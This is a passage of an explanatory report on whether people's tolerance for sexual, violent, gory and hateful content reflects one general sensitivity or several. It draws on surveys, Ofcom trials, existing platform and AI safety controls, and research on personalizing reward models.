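Americans and Brazilians ranked violence as clearly worse than sexual content, while Egyptians, Indians and Filipinos did the reverse. Only about 100 people in each country judged each kind of content, so the small gaps for Vietnam, Turkey and Indonesia may be due to chance.

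These rankings don't show whether an Egyptian who is unusually strict about sex is also unusually strict about violence, but the data behind them could. Jiang and colleagues published the participants' answers, including ratings of how upsetting each kind of content was. The 66 kinds of content include hate speech, sexual activity, sadism and pictures of mutilated people, four categories that few other studies have asked the same people about. Researchers could use the data to test whether one general factor fits equally well in eight countries. They would first have to combine the 66 kinds into broader categories, because only about 50 people per country rated any particular pair.

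### How strict countries are about hate

Research on hate speech has mostly compared how strict countries are. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), 13,475 people in ten countries read a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Support for removing the post or suspending the account ranged from 56 per cent in the United States to 82 per cent in France. Overall, support differed little by whether the post attacked someone for their gender, sexual orientation or ethnicity. Among Americans, however, support was about 12 percentage points lower for the attack based on gender than for the one based on sexual orientation.

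*Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) summarises a survey of about 13,500 people in the same ten countries. Americans were also more lenient than average about both threats and insults in this survey. Sixty-three per cent of Americans wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, compared with 79 per cent of everyone surveyed, and 29 per cent would let users post offensive content to criticise particular groups, compared with 17 per cent overall. That looks like a difference in general strictness, although the Americans who were lenient about incitement may not be the same people who were lenient about offensive content.

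Political leaning predicts strictness better in some countries than in others. Theocharis and colleagues found that people on the right were less keen than people on the left to remove the hateful post in eight of the ten countries, but not in South Africa or Slovakia. In all ten, people who valued free speech over protection from harm were less keen to remove it. The gap between people near opposite ends of this free speech versus protection scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. A company that used people's politics to guess their views on hate speech would therefore do worse in Slovakia than in Britain.

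A person's country is a poor predictor of how strictly they judge offensive content. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated the offensiveness of about 35 online comments on a five-point scale. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for wider regions. People everywhere seem to have a personal level of strictness that carries over from one comment to the next, although some of the 39.5 per cent will reflect their habits in using the rating scale. All the participants were fluent in English, which probably made the countries look more alike than they are.

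The same participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Those who scored a point higher on care than their country's average rated comments .14 of a point more offensive, and the difference for purity was .05. These links were strongest in the Arab countries but reversed in the region that included China, where people who cared more about suffering or purity found the comments less offensive.

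A link that changes direction is a stronger sign of a difference in structure than any gap between averages, because it suggests that offensiveness ratings reflect different concerns in different places. But this result is one of the least secure in the study. Davani and colleagues think it may be due to the Chinese participants, whose ratings were by far the lowest of any country's. More than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an age group that made up less than half of the sample everywhere else.

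## What this means for adjustable safety controls

An adjustable control lets a user, parent or developer choose how much of some kind of content to let through. The simplest version is a single dial, from lenient to strict, for all content. This would work badly for people like Ana and Ben, because they would either see scenes they hate or lose scenes they enjoy.

Separate controls would solve that problem for anyone who sets them. But most people put very little effort into settings, so designers have to weigh the drawbacks of a single control that fits badly against the likelihood that people will ignore several good ones.

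### What one dial costs

Suppose sensitivity to sex and sensitivity to violence each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at r. If one dial controls both kinds of content, the best setting for each person is the average of their two sensitivities. That average captures (1 + r)/2 of the total variation. In Zhang's student survey, offence at pornography and offence at media violence correlated at .58, so one dial would capture 79 per cent of the variation.

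If people's strictness about two categories correlates at r = .58, 30 per cent of them would still be stricter than average about one category and more lenient than average about the other. The formula for this share is arccos(r)/π.

The 30 per cent includes people who are close to average on both categories and would hardly notice the problem. A better measure of the problem is how far the dial is from what each person wants. It is too strict about one category and too lenient about the other, each by half the difference between the person's two sensitivities. The last column of the table shows how many people have an error of more than half a standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average person and someone stricter than 69 per cent of people.

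| Correlation | Variation that one dial captures | People on opposite sides of the two averages | People for whom the dial is off by more than half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| .58 | 79% | 30% | 28% |
| .80 | 90% | 20% | 11% |

If everyone had the average setting and no dial, 62 per cent of people would be that far off for any given category. One dial is therefore much better than none, even when the correlation is only .30.

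A dial that covers more categories fits each of them less well. If people's sensitivities to sex, violence, gore and hate all correlate with one another at .58, one dial captures 69 per cent of the variation in sensitivity. For any given category, it is more than half a standard deviation off for 37 per cent of people. That share rises to 49 per cent if the correlation is .30 and falls to 20 per cent if it is .80.

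Which row of the table applies depends on which categories share the dial. Tybur and colleagues found correlations of .34 to .42 between pathogen and sexual disgust, close to the top row. Scrivner found higher correlations between curiosity about violence and curiosity about damaged bodies, at least by one of his two methods. A single dial would therefore probably suit violence and gore better than it would suit either one combined with sex. The figure of .58 is uncertain, because a shared rating scale can raise the correlation between two answers and careless answers can lower it.

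With four separate controls instead of a single dial, people make four choices instead of one. If each control has four levels, the number of possible combinations rises from four to 256, but nobody has to compare them all. The bigger difficulty is that many people don't choose a setting at all.

### How people treat the settings they have

Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues explain in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* that Britain's Online Safety Act requires certain platforms to give users some control over the content they see. Ofcom, which enforces the act, ran two trials with the Behavioural Insights Team. Both used a mock social network called WeConnect, with a single setting that offered two options, "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content".

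The Behavioural Insights Team and Ofcom's *Testing content controls to tackle online harms* (2024) describes the first trial, in which 3,500 adults chose a setting when they signed up. Twelve of the 24 posts in the unrestricted feed were sensitive, compared with two in the reduced feed. They took a median of six seconds to choose, and only 20 clicked to find out what counted as sensitive.

When neither option was preselected, 24 per cent of participants chose the reduced feed. Showing examples of sensitive content on the page raised this to 29 per cent, while preselecting the unrestricted feed lowered it to 15 per cent. In a smaller experiment added later, the Behavioural Insights Team preselected the reduced feed, and 42 per cent accepted it.

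When asked after browsing the feed, 88 per cent of people chose to keep their setting. This alone doesn't show that most had chosen well, because preselection had changed the share choosing the reduced feed by 27 percentage points, so many people evidently had no firm preference. Among those who changed their setting, the most common reason was curiosity about what would happen (38 per cent), ahead of having seen something upsetting (32 per cent).

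A badly fitting control matters little to people who don't much mind which feed they get. Finer controls matter more to those who do mind, and they may be a minority. Only 26 per cent of the social media users in the trial said they had ever changed such a setting on a real platform. Those who had were twice as likely as those who hadn't to say that distrust of how platforms categorise content had put them off changing settings (14 per cent compared with 7).

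In the second trial, Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team tested whether reminders would help 3,602 adults browsing a feed that they could restrict at any time. Without a reminder, 4 per cent checked the setting. A pop-up about taking control of the feed raised this to 17 per cent, and one that stressed how easy the setting was to change raised it to 23 per cent. The second message worked best after people had engaged with sensitive posts, when 25 per cent checked the setting.

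People can check a setting and still not end up with the one they prefer. At the end of the trial, 8 per cent of participants had the reduced feed, although 49 per cent said it was what they were usually comfortable seeing. The final setting matched the stated preference for 36 per cent of people who got no reminder and about 46 per cent of those who got one. Some of the mismatch is probably due to the trial itself, since few people would bother to adjust a mock feed they expected to use for a couple of minutes. The mismatch also includes the 12 per cent who said they didn't know what they preferred.

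Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) advises readers to trust the differences between designs more than the absolute percentages, because an online experiment can't fully reproduce real behaviour. Those differences suggest that a control's default setting affects what people see at least as much as the number of controls. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that content controls may be "a blunt tool" and that people may prefer to skip posts or block accounts as they go.

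Neither trial can show whether people would use separate settings for separate categories, because one setting covered all the sensitive posts. Those posts contained hate, violence and misinformation but no sexual content. One participant seemed to want more specific control: "I only don't want to see specific things so i just block hashtags".

Users' habit of leaving settings alone also makes a company's records a poor guide to how many separate controls they need. Suppose half of all users never open the settings page, so their filters for sex and violence both stay on the lenient default. The other half choose between lenient and strict for each category by coin toss. The two settings will correlate at .33 across all users, even though no one's choice about sex affected their choice about violence. The company would see what looks like a general sensitivity to harmful content, but the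 correlation comes from the users who never changed their settings.

A newer trial gives some reason to worry about this. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports that teenagers and adults mostly kept protective defaults for location sharing, direct messages and the growth of their networks, at similar rates for every type of setting. Ofcom thinks this may be because people tend to leave defaults alone, rather than because they have a preference about each setting.

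### What users say they want

People are more enthusiastic about controls in surveys than in practice. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) asked 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Participants saw a setting that ran from "no moderation" to "a lot of moderation". They said whether platforms should offer it to everyone, whether platforms should remove the content for all users, and which of the two they would choose.

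| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support removal for everyone | 73% | 73% | 66% |
| Support a personal setting | 70% | 73% | 72% |
| Prefer a personal setting to removal | 52% | 52% | 55% |

Many people supported both approaches, and when they had to choose one, they split almost evenly. With a sample of this size, 52 per cent is too close to half to show a majority. The personal option also attracted people who wanted no filtering, since they could set it to "no moderation".

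The survey doesn't report whether the same people were strict about all three categories, but the traits that predicted support for removal give some indirect evidence. Women supported removal more than men did, by about the same amount for each category (standardised coefficients of .13 to .17), as we would expect if they had a higher general sensitivity. By contrast, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support removing hate speech (.16) and slightly more likely to support removing violent content (.09), but the two groups didn't clearly differ on sexual content. A control that used a person's politics to guess all three settings would therefore do badly on sexual content.

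People who thought the content strongly influenced others were less likely to choose a personal setting. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived influence, the odds of choosing one fell by 26 per cent for hate speech, 25 per cent for violence and 14 per cent for sexual content. That makes sense, because hiding a post from yourself doesn't stop it from influencing other people.

Interviews give a better idea of why people leave controls alone. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 24 social media users tried four kinds of filter on a simulated feed. One blocked chosen words, one was an on–off switch for toxic posts, and two were sliders. The participants also looked at screenshots of commercial tools, including Intel's Bleep, which has a slider for each type of abuse in voice chat, such as misogyny and name-calling.

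Many interviewees were excited by Bleep's separate sliders. But several didn't want to filter much, because they worried more about missing something important than about seeing something unpleasant. One man had been troubled by a beheading video in his feed but still didn't want a filter to hide such things. A comedian who had received rape threats wanted to see them, because they might warn her of danger offline. You couldn't tell from either person's settings how upsetting they found the content.

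Interviewees also struggled to understand what the controls did. Word filters made sense to them, but "toxicity" seemed subjective, and one man couldn't see why a slider treated one insult as worse than another. A woman who didn't mind name-calling but wanted to avoid misogyny asked what would happen to a post that contained both. Any design with separate categories needs a rule for such posts. The safest rule is to apply the user's strictest relevant setting, but that would also hide war films that contain a rape scene from someone who is strict only about sex.

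Jhaver and colleagues recruited these 24 people through social media and favoured those who knew about moderation tools or had encountered a lot of toxic content, so they were not typical users. If even they found the categories confusing, adding more could make a control harder to use correctly, however well the categories matched people's sensitivities.

### Controls already in use

Existing controls differ in how many settings they offer and in what the levels mean. Instagram has used a single setting for sensitive content since 2021. The 2022 version had three levels and covered sexually suggestive posts, violence and promotions for things like vaping. This single setting would work well for people who are similarly strict about all three kinds of content, but Ana and Ben would have no good option.

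Bluesky, a social network, has gone much further in the other direction. In 2025 its users could hide, show or put a warning on posts with particular labels. The standard labels included separate ones for pornography, sexually suggestive material and other nudity, but only one for graphic media. This suits Ana, who could hide sex scenes and keep the gore. It also lets people make finer distinctions about sex than about anything else. A trauma patient who can't look at violence but doesn't mind surgery would have to use the same setting for both.

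Some controls are for developers who build products with AI models, not for the products' users. Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API, which developers use to access its models, listed separate thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but none specifically for gore. Microsoft's Azure filters had separate thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Both designs fit the idea of separate sensitivities, but the developer chooses one set of thresholds for all of an app's users, who may differ as much as Ana and Ben do.

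Their thresholds also differed. Azure's were based on how severe the content was, and Gemini's on how likely it was to be unsafe. Only Azure's correspond to a person's threshold for how much they will tolerate.

*OpenGuardrails* shows why this matters. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, introduce a guard model, which is an AI model that checks the messages going into and out of another one. With each request, a developer can choose which categories to check and set one sensitivity threshold. The guard model starts its verdict with either "safe" or "unsafe". It gives each of these words a score, z, and the software turns the two scores into a probability:

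probability of unsafe = exp(z for unsafe) ÷ (exp(z for safe) + exp(z for unsafe))

The filter flags a message if the guard model's estimate of the probability that it is harmful is at or above a threshold, for which Wang and Li suggest values of .3, .5 or .7. Suppose the model gives a mild but unmistakable insult a probability of .95, and an ambiguous death threat a probability of .40. A developer who raised the threshold from .3 to .7 to allow minor rudeness would still block the insult but let the threat through. Moving the threshold changes how probable harm must be before the filter flags a message, which is only loosely related to how much unpleasantness a person will tolerate.

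A single threshold also covers every category that the developer has switched on. Ana could switch off the check for violence, but she couldn't be very strict about sex and only moderately strict about hate. Each request can have its own configuration, so a developer could get round this by running the model on the same message once per category, with a different threshold each time.

Wang and Li contrast their system with Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a single control that has two settings, strict and loose. Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial". The strict setting treats all of that content as unsafe, and the loose setting treats all of it as safe. The scores below, from Wang and Li's tests of the largest version, combine accuracy in spotting unsafe messages with success in avoiding false alarms. Higher is better.

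| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

Strict mode agreed better with the labels in the first set, and loose mode with those in the other two. Much of the disagreement between labelling teams therefore seems to be about overall strictness, which a single dial can adjust for. The teams were following written guidelines, though, so the results may be weak evidence of how their members would want their own feeds filtered.

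### ChatGPT's adult and teen modes

OpenAI has planned or built two modes for ChatGPT that group content differently. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. When critics objected, he replied that the company was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

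This "adult mode" would have given sexual content its own switch, so Ben could have turned it on without also getting more gore. According to the news site Parameter, the plan also divided sexual content by medium, allowing explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video.

OpenAI delayed the mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company first wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT restricted erotic content for everyone, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

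ChatGPT's teen version tightens limits on many kinds of content at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) says the company automatically places people in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. They get stronger protections covering self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* adds romantic roleplay and extreme beauty standards to the list, but neither source names hate.

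Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also manage a setting for sensitive content. Most of their other controls cover features, such as voice mode and image generation, or the hours when the teenager can use ChatGPT. So it is easier for parents to set different rules for voice and text than for sexual and violent content.

OpenAI says it based this bundle of protections on developmental science and expert advice about what is appropriate for teenagers, so the bundle doesn't show that the company thinks they have one general sensitivity. Two 15-year-olds could have opposite profiles, like Ana and Ben, and an adult might still have good reasons to limit both sexual and violent content for each of them.

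The number of switches also matters less if the filters behind them don't work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the teen version and found that its safeguards weren't working as promised.

### The design that each view favours

If people have one general sensitivity, the best control is a single dial. Designers would mainly need to rank content by severity, so that each step up the dial removes the next worst material in every category. They would also need to choose the default setting carefully, because many people will never change it.

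If sensitivities are separate, each needs its own control, but these may not be the four controls that the usual categories suggest. The evidence is strongest for separating sex from violence. Hate should also have its own control, because political groups' differences over hate don't match their differences over sex. Violence and gore could share a control, perhaps with an extra option for medical images.

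If people have a general sensitivity with specific ones beneath it, the natural design is a dial that sets the starting level for every category and lets users override it for any of them. Ana would set the dial to lenient and then choose a stricter setting for sexual content. Someone equally strict about everything would only need to set the dial.

The earlier calculation roughly estimates how much effort this saves, assuming that people override a category whenever the dial is off by more than half a standard deviation and that the four sensitivities all correlate equally with each other.

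| Correlation | Average number of overrides | Average number of choices, including the dial |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| .58 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| .80 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Four separate controls would take four choices. A single dial with overrides would take far fewer if the correlations are high, but only somewhat fewer if they are low. These figures are for people who set the dial to their average strictness across the four categories. Someone who is strict only about sex could instead set it to suit the other three categories and override it only for sex.

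The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on knowing which view is right. Few people will need the overrides if sensitivity is mostly general, and the people who care most can use them if it is mostly specific. If nobody opens the settings page, the result is no worse than a single dial with the same default setting.

The main objection to adding overrides is that the extra options might confuse people or put them off setting even the dial. The Ofcom trials can't settle this because they offered only one setting. A platform could test it by randomly giving some users a dial alone and others a dial with overrides, then counting how often each group hides posts that got through or opens posts that the filter covered. If overrides help, the group that has them should do both less often. This would be better than counting how many people use the overrides, since a feature that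 10 per cent of people use could still matter a great deal to them.

If content and setting matter more than the viewer, none of these profiles will work very well. People would do better with tools that let them decide case by case, such as warnings or blurred pictures they can uncover. Filters that people describe in their own words, like those Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built, would help those who want to avoid pregnancy announcements or pictures of food.

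Tools like these can also work alongside a dial. When someone hides several gory posts in a row, the platform could ask whether they want less gore in general. This is probably a good moment to ask, since people in Ofcom's second trial were more willing to check their setting after engaging with sensitive content. The question would also cover only one kind of content, so the user wouldn't have to understand a whole page of categories first.

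Choosing people's starting levels by their country, age or politics would help very little with offensive comments. In the study by Davani and colleagues, ratings differed far more between individuals than between countries. Countries may need different starting levels for sex and violence, because Egyptians and Americans tend to disagree about which is worse, but one default for a whole country would still miss most of the differences between people.

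### Limits that no user can change, and settings for children

Adjustable controls can reflect what someone wants to see, but they shouldn't change limits that protect other people. Sexual images of children harm the children in them however tolerant the viewer is, and a credible threat endangers its target even if everyone else has filtered it out. According to Google's 2025 documentation, the Gemini API always blocked content that endangered children, whatever thresholds the developer had chosen.

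Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees made a similar distinction. All of them thought platforms should remove calls to violence and malicious disinformation for everyone, but many wanted to decide for themselves about milder material.

Knowing how many dimensions people's sensitivity has therefore does little to help decide where the fixed limits should be. Even if strictness about sexual content correlated perfectly with strictness about violent content, we still wouldn't know whether either kind of content does enough harm to justify removing it for everyone. Hate speech is the hardest case because it can upset the reader and also harm the group it attacks. A personal filter only protects the reader, which may be one reason Americans in Jhaver and Zhang's survey were so evenly divided on how to handle hate speech.

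Designers should also tell users which limits are fixed. Otherwise someone who turns a dial to its most lenient position and still gets a refusal may think the control is broken. One of the options in Jhaver and Zhang's survey was "no moderation", but a platform that removes illegal material can't offer that.

A setting that a parent chooses for a child reflects what the parent thinks would harm the child, which can differ from what the parent avoids. A father who enjoys violent films might not let his daughter watch them, and a mother who can't stand the sight of blood might be happy for her son to watch surgery videos because he wants to be a doctor. Software that estimated a child's settings from what a parent watches would get both wrong. It should instead ask parents about the child, with a separate question for each category if parents' worries about sex and violence differ.

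Children also have their own preferences. In an earlier Ofcom trial, about half of the children chose to keep harmful content out of their recommendations when there was no default setting, and nearly seven in ten kept the protective setting when it was the default. In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online*, the main reasons children gave for not using the restrictions were that they wanted to see what was on the platform (56 per cent), knew they could change the setting later (41 per cent) or didn't want to miss what their friends might see (32 per cent). None of these reasons implies that the content wouldn't upset them, so a child who turns a filter off may still be upset by what it was hiding.

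Whether a child should be able to turn off a safety setting depends as much on who should have authority over it as on the child's sensitivity. Ofcom found broad support among both teenagers and adults for giving under-18s some safety settings that they can't change. ChatGPT gives teenagers the stricter version automatically, but Fortune (2026) reports that its parental controls work only if both the teenager and the parent opt in. OpenAI also estimates ages instead of verifying them, so some adults will probably get a teenager's limits and some teenagers an adult's.

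## What this means for preference models

A preference model estimates what people want to avoid from their ratings or choices, so they don't have to state it as they would with an adjustable control. AI companies use such models, usually called reward models, to train chatbots. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned a single standard for what is too violent or too sexual, the chatbot will apply that standard to everyone.

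### One reward for everyone

Most reward models learn from paired choices. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score, called its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

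If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard training treats all those choices as if they came from a single reward that everyone shares.

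Suppose a chatbot writes a gory version and an erotic version of the same story. People like Ana prefer the gory one and people like Ben prefer the erotic one, each by two points. If the two groups are equally common, their choices cancel out and the model gives both stories the same score. If 70 per cent of people are like Ana, the gory story is chosen 65 per cent of the time and the model gives it a lead of 0.63 points, even though everyone prefers one story or the other by two points.

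Ratings have the same problem. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average rating, so if Ana rates her discomfort with a fight scene 1 and Ben rates his 8, it will predict 4.5 for both. More data from the same people won't help, because the model's input doesn't identify the rater.

### The four views as models

To predict what each person wants, a model has to learn something about that person, and how much depends on whether sensitivity has one dimension or many. Let h(x) be the severity of content x, and let t be a person's threshold, the severity above which they want content hidden.

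| View | Hide x if | What the model learns about a person |
|---|---|---|
| One general sensitivity | h(x) > t | One threshold |
| Separate sensitivities | hₖ(x) > tₖ for any category k | A threshold for each category |
| General and specific | hₖ(x) > tₖ for any category k, where tₖ = g + dₖ | A general level, g, and a departure from it, dₖ, for each category |
| Content and setting | h(x, person, situation) > t | How the person reacts in different situations |

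Suppose Ana accepts violence and gore up to a severity of 8 out of 10, but nudity and sex only up to 2. A model with one threshold would set it at about 5, so it would hide a severity-6 fight that she would accept and show her a severity-4 sex scene that she would not. A model with a general level and an adjustment for each type of content would set her level at 5, then add 3 for violence and gore and subtract 3 for nudity and sex.

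Any set of separate thresholds can be rewritten as an overall level and departures from it, so with enough data the second and third models would treat Ana identically. They differ when data are scarce. If Ana has answered questions only about violence, the third model will predict that she is fairly tolerant of sex too, because it assumes most departures are small. A model that treats the thresholds as unrelated will predict that her tolerance of sex is average. That prediction is more accurate for Ana, but it will be less accurate for most people if the sensitivities are correlated.

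The fourth model can describe almost anyone, but it needs the most data. If every situation could have its own effect on every person, we could not predict Ben's reaction to a documentary from his reaction to a horror film. A practical version would have to assume that some effects are common to most people, such as being less comfortable with sex scenes when their parents are in the room.

Paired choices can also hide people's thresholds, which the first model needs to learn. If two people rank scenes in the same order, both may choose the milder of any two scenes, even if one person is far stricter than the other. Each person's threshold cancels out when the formula subtracts one scene's reward from the other's. Letting people choose between seeing the content and getting a refusal solves this. If a refusal has a reward of 0 and seeing the content has a reward of t − h(x), someone will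 choose to see content one point below their threshold 73 per cent of the time, and content one point above it 27 per cent of the time.

### Learning the number of dimensions from choices

Designers don't have to fix the categories in advance. A low-rank reward model learns a few shared components from many people's choices, and treats each person's reward for an answer as a weighted sum of them:

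reward = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … + wₖ × cₖ

The answer's component scores, c, are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights, w. If one component measured gore and another measured sexual explicitness, Ana's weight would be near zero for gore and strongly negative for sexual explicitness. The method is closely related to factor analysis, with the weights corresponding to a person's factor scores.

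Researchers can fit the model with one component, then two, then three, and see when adding more stops improving its predictions of choices outside the training data. For choices about harmful content, the number of components at that point would be a direct measure of how many dimensions sensitivity has.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran this kind of test on general preferences using PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Because different people had rated different answers, the researchers added simulated ratings from AI models, so that each prompt had 50 users' preferences. With 40 answers from each user, using more than about six components brought little improvement. But these components describe differences in taste among simulated users, which may have more to do with length or formality than with violence.

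They also compared their method with two earlier ones. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to summarise a person's past choices as a list of numbers, which the reward model takes into account. PAL, a framework for pluralistic alignment, gives each person an ideal point and scores answers higher the closer they are to it. An ideal point could suit someone who wants some violence in a war story but not too much. A single weight can't represent this preference, because adding violence would either always raise the score or always lower it.

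The next table shows how often an AI judge, playing the part of a simulated user, preferred personalised answers to the original model's.

| Method | After 5 choices | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted components | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

In one test, the weighted-components method learned from 15 choices by each of 28 volunteers, who then preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but nobody checked whether the volunteers would have liked answers tailored to another volunteer just as much, so some of the gain may have come from tastes that most of them shared.

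*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a similar method predicted real PRISM users' choices with 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.5 per cent for one shared reward, but that result hasn't held up. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that *LoRe*'s published code put stray brackets and quotation marks in the formatting that made rejected answers look different from chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected answer without learning anything about preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, the code's accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model it started from.

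They then built a model that splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They tested it on PRISM and on 200 people from another dataset, Community Alignment, half of whom had made at least 225 choices. Only the shared part improved predictions. Removing the personal part from the Community Alignment model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, personal weights based on five choices lowered accuracy by about one point, and weights based on 50 choices brought no gain.

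The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. For artificial users with built-in differences, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. They stress that weaker preferences, or ones their model can't represent, may still exist in the real data.

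People may differ in sensitivity even if these choices don't show it. Most of the choices were between two chatbot answers, which are rarely gory or pornographic, and someone's tolerance for gore can't affect a choice between two recipes.

None of these papers reports how many components are needed to describe safety judgements. The *PluriHarms* ratings of requests to an AI assistant would be better than PRISM for testing this, because everyone rated the same requests.

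The number of components would depend partly on the type of model. Bose and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so with only one component everyone must like the same things. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation, this kind of model needed two components to reach 89 per cent accuracy, while a model that allowed negative weights reached it with one. Different sets of components can also produce identical rewards, so individual components needn't correspond to sex, violence or anything else that people would recognise.

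### What to ask a new user

Suppose people's tolerances for violence and for sexual content correlate at .58, as offence at media violence and at pornography did in Zhang's student survey. Even a perfect measure of tolerance for violence would then explain only about 34 per cent (.58 squared) of the variance in tolerance for sexual content.

If a new user is one standard deviation stricter than average about violence, the best guess is that they are .58 of a standard deviation stricter than average about sex. But the 95 per cent range runs from about one standard deviation more lenient than average to more than two standard deviations stricter, so a model that relied on the best guess would be badly wrong about many people.

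Asking people about sexual content predicts their tolerance for it better than knowing their tolerance for violence does, even if their answers are unreliable. If half of the variation in answers were noise, one question about sex would explain 50 per cent of the variance in tolerance for sexual content, while perfect knowledge of someone's tolerance for violence would explain 34 per cent.

The next table extends this to four categories, such as violence, sex, hate and gore, with equal correlations between every pair of sensitivities. It shows the average share of the variation in the four sensitivities that a model could predict from different sets of questions.

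| Correlation | 4 questions, all about violence | 4 questions, one per category | 8 questions, two per category | 20 questions, five per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 25% | 53% | 68% | 84% |
| .58 | 40% | 60% | 72% | 85% |
| .80 | 58% | 68% | 78% | 88% |

Spreading the questions across categories is better in every row, so designers don't need to know the true correlation to make this choice. The correlation matters more when deciding how many questions to ask. At a correlation of .80, four questions predict as much as eight do at .30, because each answer also provides a lot of information about the other categories. With 20 questions, the correlation hardly matters.

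Choosing each question in light of earlier answers can reduce the number needed, because an answer is most informative when the model can't predict it. If a user has already accepted a bloody fight, there is little point in asking about a shoving match. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice that could go either way is about five times as informative about someone's threshold as one the model can predict with 95 per cent confidence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen in roughly this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

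When a model has only a few answers from a user, it should adjust its estimates for that user toward the average. Suppose the average threshold for gore is 5 and a new user's one answer suggests 8. If half of the variation in such answers is noise, the best estimate is 6.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to low-rank models. It criticises earlier methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation and ignoring how uncertain they are.

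### A personal threshold for toxicity

A large study has already tested the simplest of the four models. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and to say which ones they personally didn't want to see. They compared the answers with scores from Perspective, a Google tool that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. In the terms used above, Perspective's score is h(x), and each person has one threshold.

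Thresholds were chosen to best balance catching unwanted comments against hiding wanted ones. The best single threshold for everyone agreed with people's wishes only 37 per cent of the time. With a separate threshold for each person, average agreement rose to 68 per cent, and 71.5 per cent of people got a more accurate filter.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the shared threshold was so low that it hid nearly everything. Judging from its accuracy and precision, people wanted to hide only about 35 per cent of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues also don't mention testing the thresholds on new comments. With only 20 ratings per person, the best threshold will partly reflect chance variation in those ratings.

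A personal threshold also can't fix a score that ranks comments badly. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of .83, although nobody who rated it found it toxic. Perspective also missed many attacks on women and minorities. Someone who doesn't mind swearing but hates racism would need a separate score for each.

Adding scores for separate categories is also difficult because readers often disagreed about whether a comment was, say, a threat or an insult, even when they all called it toxic. A model that learned one person's threshold for threats might therefore apply it to comments that person considers insults.

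### Predicting individual harm ratings

*PluriHarms* also tested how well AI models could predict each person's harm ratings. The researchers split the 150 requests at random, using 100 to adapt the models and 50 to test them.

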